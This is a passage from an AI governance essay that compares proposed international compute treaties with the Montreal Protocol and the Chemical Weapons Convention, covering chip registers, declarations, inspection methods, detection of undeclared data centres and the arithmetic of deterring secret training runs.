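Suppose a country would lose $10 billion a year in business by giving up frontier training, and a treaty offers it access to chips worth $12 billion. It gains $2 billion by joining. If its government also values the models at $30 billion for defence, it loses $28 billion by joining, and no existing environmental fund could cover that loss. But much of that military value comes from having better models than a rival. If the rival accepted the same limit and inspectors could confirm it, the military value might fall to $5 billion and the loss to $3 billion.

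Verified restraint by a rival could therefore be worth more than any payment. In September, neither leading government seemed ready to offer it. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

### Copying and hidden training

Even with a perfect chip register, regulators could not recall a model that somebody has already published. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using open weights, and aim only to prevent large modifications by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s to run, just over the draft's limit of 16, so in principle its users would need a monitored facility, but people could run smaller models without one. Closing a factory prevents future CFC emissions, but stopping a developer does not remove the copies that other people hold,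 so an AI treaty has to take effect before anyone trains and releases a dangerous model.

Secret training also releases nothing like the CFC-11 that scientists measured in Hawaii, so governments would have to look for buildings, electricity use and purchases. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find data centres of different sizes, and how long each would take to complete a training run, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

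| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic, which would make these runs about two and a half times as fast. Either way, a limit at 10²⁶ FLOP looks enforceable with today's methods, because breaking it within a year would require a data centre that is probably visible. A limit at 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to enforce.

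### Is the Montreal Protocol still a useful precedent?

People have cited the Protocol in support of AI treaties for several years. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) used the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for an international body to oversee advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and help with the costs, and notes that AI develops faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

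AI lacks several of the Montreal Protocol's advantages. When Dlal praised the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, one reader replied that it had solved an "exceptionally easy problem", with few plants and easy substitutes, and was a poor guide to AI. The reader overstated how easy the problem was, because the substitutes were still unproven.

Others defend the Montreal Protocol as a precedent because of its methods. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which looks for lessons for geoengineering, credits the Protocol's success largely to limits on quantities that governments could measure directly, rather than on the thickness of the ozone layer. Governments could limit training compute for AI in the same way, though compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for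 Cyberspace* (2024) applies the treaty's mix of incentives and penalties to cyber threats, an area where governments have military interests, as they do in AI.

Another reply to Dlal's post argued that a handful of companies in one country had all the frontier models, so pausing them for a while would not be very hard. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would gain about six months if only American companies stopped, or a couple of years if Chinese ones did too. The small number of suppliers could make a short pause feasible, but a longer one would need the cooperation of countries that do not yet have a frontier developer.

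## Declaring and inspecting many AI sites

If chip makers and AI developers become too numerous to control through a few suppliers, governments could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies would declare their data centres and large training runs, and inspectors would visit some of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system modelled on the OPCW's. Chips would report on their own use, cloud companies would keep logs tied to verified customers, and inspectors would audit major data centres and any site a government challenged. The proposal assumes that the OPCW's mix of methods makes secret weapons programmes hard to maintain, although Syria hid part of its chemical weapons programme for years.

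### What companies would declare

An AI treaty would have to rank data centres and training runs by size, much as the Convention ranks chemicals by danger. The tiers below are only an illustration.

| Data centre (H100-equivalents) | What the owner declares | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | Every chip, and each large training run in advance | Inspectors always on site |
| 10,000–100,000 | Every chip, and each large training run in advance | About once a year |
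| 1,000–10,000 | Number of chips and main uses, once a year | By lottery |
| Under 1,000 | Nothing | Only after a challenge |

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter rules. Their register of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would list each cluster's location, its chips and their serial numbers, and the connections between them. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, which Scher and colleagues estimate 16 H100s could reach in about a week. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show officials their code and data beforehand. They would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the run used only methods on an approved list.

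Proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Declarations would probably go through national authorities, as they do for chemicals. Suppose a Norwegian company rents 8,000 H100s to a French developer for 60 days. The company reports the chips and their use to Norway's authority, the developer reports its training run to France's, and both authorities send the figures to an international inspectorate. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. If the developer declared a run of only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspectorate would ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. The explanation would often be innocent, such as experiments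 or a failed run, as it probably is for most mismatches in the OPCW's trade figures.

Inspectors would also learn less from a data centre's declaration than from a chemical plant's, because chips used to answer customers' questions one day could be used to train a new model the next.

### What inspectors could check

Counting chips is the easiest check. Inspectors could open racks and compare serial numbers with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls on-site inspection of exported chips an established method and remote video inspection a fairly established one. It also proposes a new method, asking buyers at short notice to send back chips. A buyer that had secretly resold its chips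 could not comply. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods for later treaties. The US Congress is already considering a bill to require location tracking for exported advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Power meters can show whether chips that should be off are running. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) studies monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, which would avoid fitting a device to every chip.

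Inspectors could check a developer's logs by repeating part of the training. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick one interval at random, rerun it with the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved weights. The developer would have to commit to its records before inspectors pick the interval, or it could alter them to match the rerun. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes ways to enforce this for data audits, but notes that finding items left out of the records requires outside evidence. A developer could therefore pass the check on every declared run while hiding an undeclared one.

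Most of these methods for checking what chips do are still at the research stage. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers is working on them. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would probably have to shut data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Better tools would later let the data centres restart for permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also predicts that low-tech methods would be critical if governments needed a treaty soon.

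### Protecting weights and trade secrets

AI companies have even more reason than chemical companies to want managed access, because stolen weights are ready to run, while a stolen chemical recipe still requires a factory. Belfield would have inspectors visit only the largest clusters, and might limit them to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues' draft would bar inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from military sites and other data centres, so that inspectors have less opportunity to see unrelated secrets.

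Scher and colleagues would also let governments limit foreign inspectors' physical access to sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, and rely more on automated checks there. Governments would find such a treaty easier to accept, but they could also most easily hide a forbidden project at those sites.

In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention through inspections. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States was worried about companies' confidential information and argued that a cheating country could still hide its work in undeclared facilities. An AI treaty would have to address both objections.

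### Who would send the inspectors

Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for AI from the OPCW and similar bodies. The OPCW's Executive Council reserves seats for each region and sets some of them aside for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries. An AI council would probably need a similar compromise between the leading AI powers and other countries. Members also need a reason to stay, so an AI body could share safe uses of AI, much as the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. It would need strong technical staff to keep its rules up to date, and it might attract them more easily if it did more than police its members.

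*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. It examines inspection arrangements in 33 arms control treaties, using a database at Uppsala University. In two-country treaties, the two sides almost always inspected each other. Treaties with more members used an international organisation's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, which the article calls a strong precedent, though it is slightly less than half.

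Their inspectorate would resemble the OPCW mainly in its institutional design, especially in how it involved industry. Its main work would be continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would routinely visit only the largest sites, and would visit others when the data looked unusual or a government asked for an inspection.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, is less encouraging about whether governments would agree to any of this. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

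### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous training comes to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of enforcement do. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually spot it because its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

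In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they say nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sales records would narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers of other data-centre equipment could provide clues, although inspectors would struggle to find a site that was underwater or very secretive. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to people who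 report violations, and to their families.

A government that suspected a site could request a challenge inspection, which Scher and colleagues base on the Chemical Weapons Convention's. The country hosting the site could face at most 20 such inspections a year and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. A developer could not easily move 10,000 chips in that time, but it could delete logs and send the model elsewhere.

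The draft also makes these inspections much easier to block than the Convention does. The draft's Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Convention, blocking an inspection takes a large majority.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection. No government would have to make an accusation, which would get around governments' reluctance to request challenge inspections. But false alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. If each of 3,200 sites had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, there would be about 384 false alarms a year. Somebody would have to decide which alarms to ignore, and governments could dispute those decisions.

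### From 200 sites to 3,200

An inspectorate that can make 100 visits a year could visit half of 200 declared sites annually. If there were 3,200 sites, it could visit only about 3 per cent of them a year, or each site once every 32 years on average.

Covering smaller sites could by itself increase the number of sites that much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Many of these contain few AI chips, but the figures give some idea of how much a register could grow.

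Raising the threshold would shorten the list again. Suppose the treaty starts with 200 sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and four years later there are 3,200. Assume for simplicity that doubling the threshold halves the number of sites above it, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

| | Start | Year 4, same threshold | Year 4, higher threshold | Year 4, lower threshold |
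|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 12 |
| Declared sites | 200 | 3,200 | 200 | 260,000 |
| Share visited each year | 50% | 3% | 50% | 0.04% |
| H100s needed at the start to match the largest undeclared site | 1,000 | 81,000 | 1.3 million | 1,000 |

A threshold of 16,000 brings the visit rate back to 50 per cent. But a data centre just below it could train models that would have taken 1.3 million H100s at the start, slightly more than Anthropic was using for all its work in December 2025. Lowering the threshold to 12 keeps such models within the rules, but leaves inspectors with 260,000 sites. The data-centre estimates suggest that the number of sites rises less steeply as the threshold falls than these figures imply. If so, lowering the threshold would add fewer sites, but raising it would also remove fewer.

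Inspectors could instead concentrate on the larger sites. Suppose 20 of the 3,200 sites have resident inspectors and another 70 get one visit a year. The remaining 30 visits a year would reach each of the other 3,110 sites about once a century. This is reasonable while dangerous training needs a large data centre, but efficiency gains will gradually make the smaller sites more important. A limit of 20 visits per country, like the Convention's, would also work badly because so much of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China.

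Governments could also pay for more visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Visiting half of 3,200 AI sites would take 1,600 visits. At €400,000 each, far more than a chemical inspection costs, these would total €640 million, less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. Finding inspectors may be harder, because existing agencies pay them $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

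Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring of every declared cluster rather than sampled visits. They cite American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident inspectors, as a precedent. At that rate 3,200 sites would need 6,400 inspectors, while the OPCW has only about 500 staff in total. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore lets officials require countries to move chips into fewer data centres. The owners could go on using the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do, so a treaty could reduce the number of AI sites without reducing the number of companies. This is an advantage over regulating chemicals.

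### What one missed training run could do

A chemical plant that escapes inspection can make only a limited stock of weapons, and after an army uses them or inspectors destroy them, someone has to make more. But a training run that inspectors miss may produce a model that anyone with access can copy onto a few hard drives. If inspectors later found the data centre, they would have no way to know how many copies existed.

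Inspectors would also have little time to catch the run in progress. With 100 visits a year spread over 3,200 sites, a site has less than a 1 per cent chance of a visit during a three-month training run. Inspectors might find the run in logs later, but the model would already have been trained.

The number of violations also rises with the number of sites. Suppose one site in 1,000 cheats each year, and any visit to a cheating site exposes it. If inspectors visited 100 of 200 sites each year, they would miss one violation a decade on average. If they visited 100 of 3,200 sites, they would miss about three a year.

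Scher and colleagues fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. They write that a secret effort to build it must not succeed "even once". If they are right, occasional inspections are not enough. For less extreme dangers, the difference between chemicals and AI is smaller. A secret model adds little danger if open models can already do the same things, and running many copies still takes chips that a register could track. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would also have good reason not to give it away.

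So the comparison with chemicals fails mainly for models well beyond anything already public. Such a failure can be useful because it shows which policies will not transfer, as Hatz (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology.

### Can rare visits deter cheating?

Even a small chance of a visit may deter a company that has a lot to lose. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* shows that cheating brings no net gain on average if the chance of detection is at least G/(G + R), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and R is the loss if caught. The loss must therefore be at least equal to the gain if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and at least 31 times the gain if it is 3.1 per cent.

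If a secret training run were worth $100 million, the penalty would have to be $3.1 billion to deter it. OpenAI could lose far more than that if a government cut off its access to chips. But a start-up with $50 million cannot lose $3.1 billion, so the same threat would not deter it. As training gets cheaper, more of the companies able to break the rules will be this small.

A site that cheats repeatedly is more likely to be caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of detection over c rounds of inspection as 1 − (1 − dm/n)ᶜ, where inspectors visit m of n sites each round and notice a violation at a visited site with probability d. With 100 visits a year and d = 0.5, a site that cheated for five years would have a 76 per cent chance of being caught if there were 200 sites, but only 8 per cent if there were 3,200. Doubling d would help as much as doubling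 the number of visits, so better tools could partly make up for a shortage of inspectors.

Governments are harder to deter than companies. Wasil and colleagues point out that the OPCW depends on the UN Security Council for strong enforcement, and that Russia used its veto to protect Syria. The United States and China have vetoes too, so the Council could not punish either for a secret training run. Scher and colleagues' draft would let countries respond on their own, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military force against data centres. That threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers.
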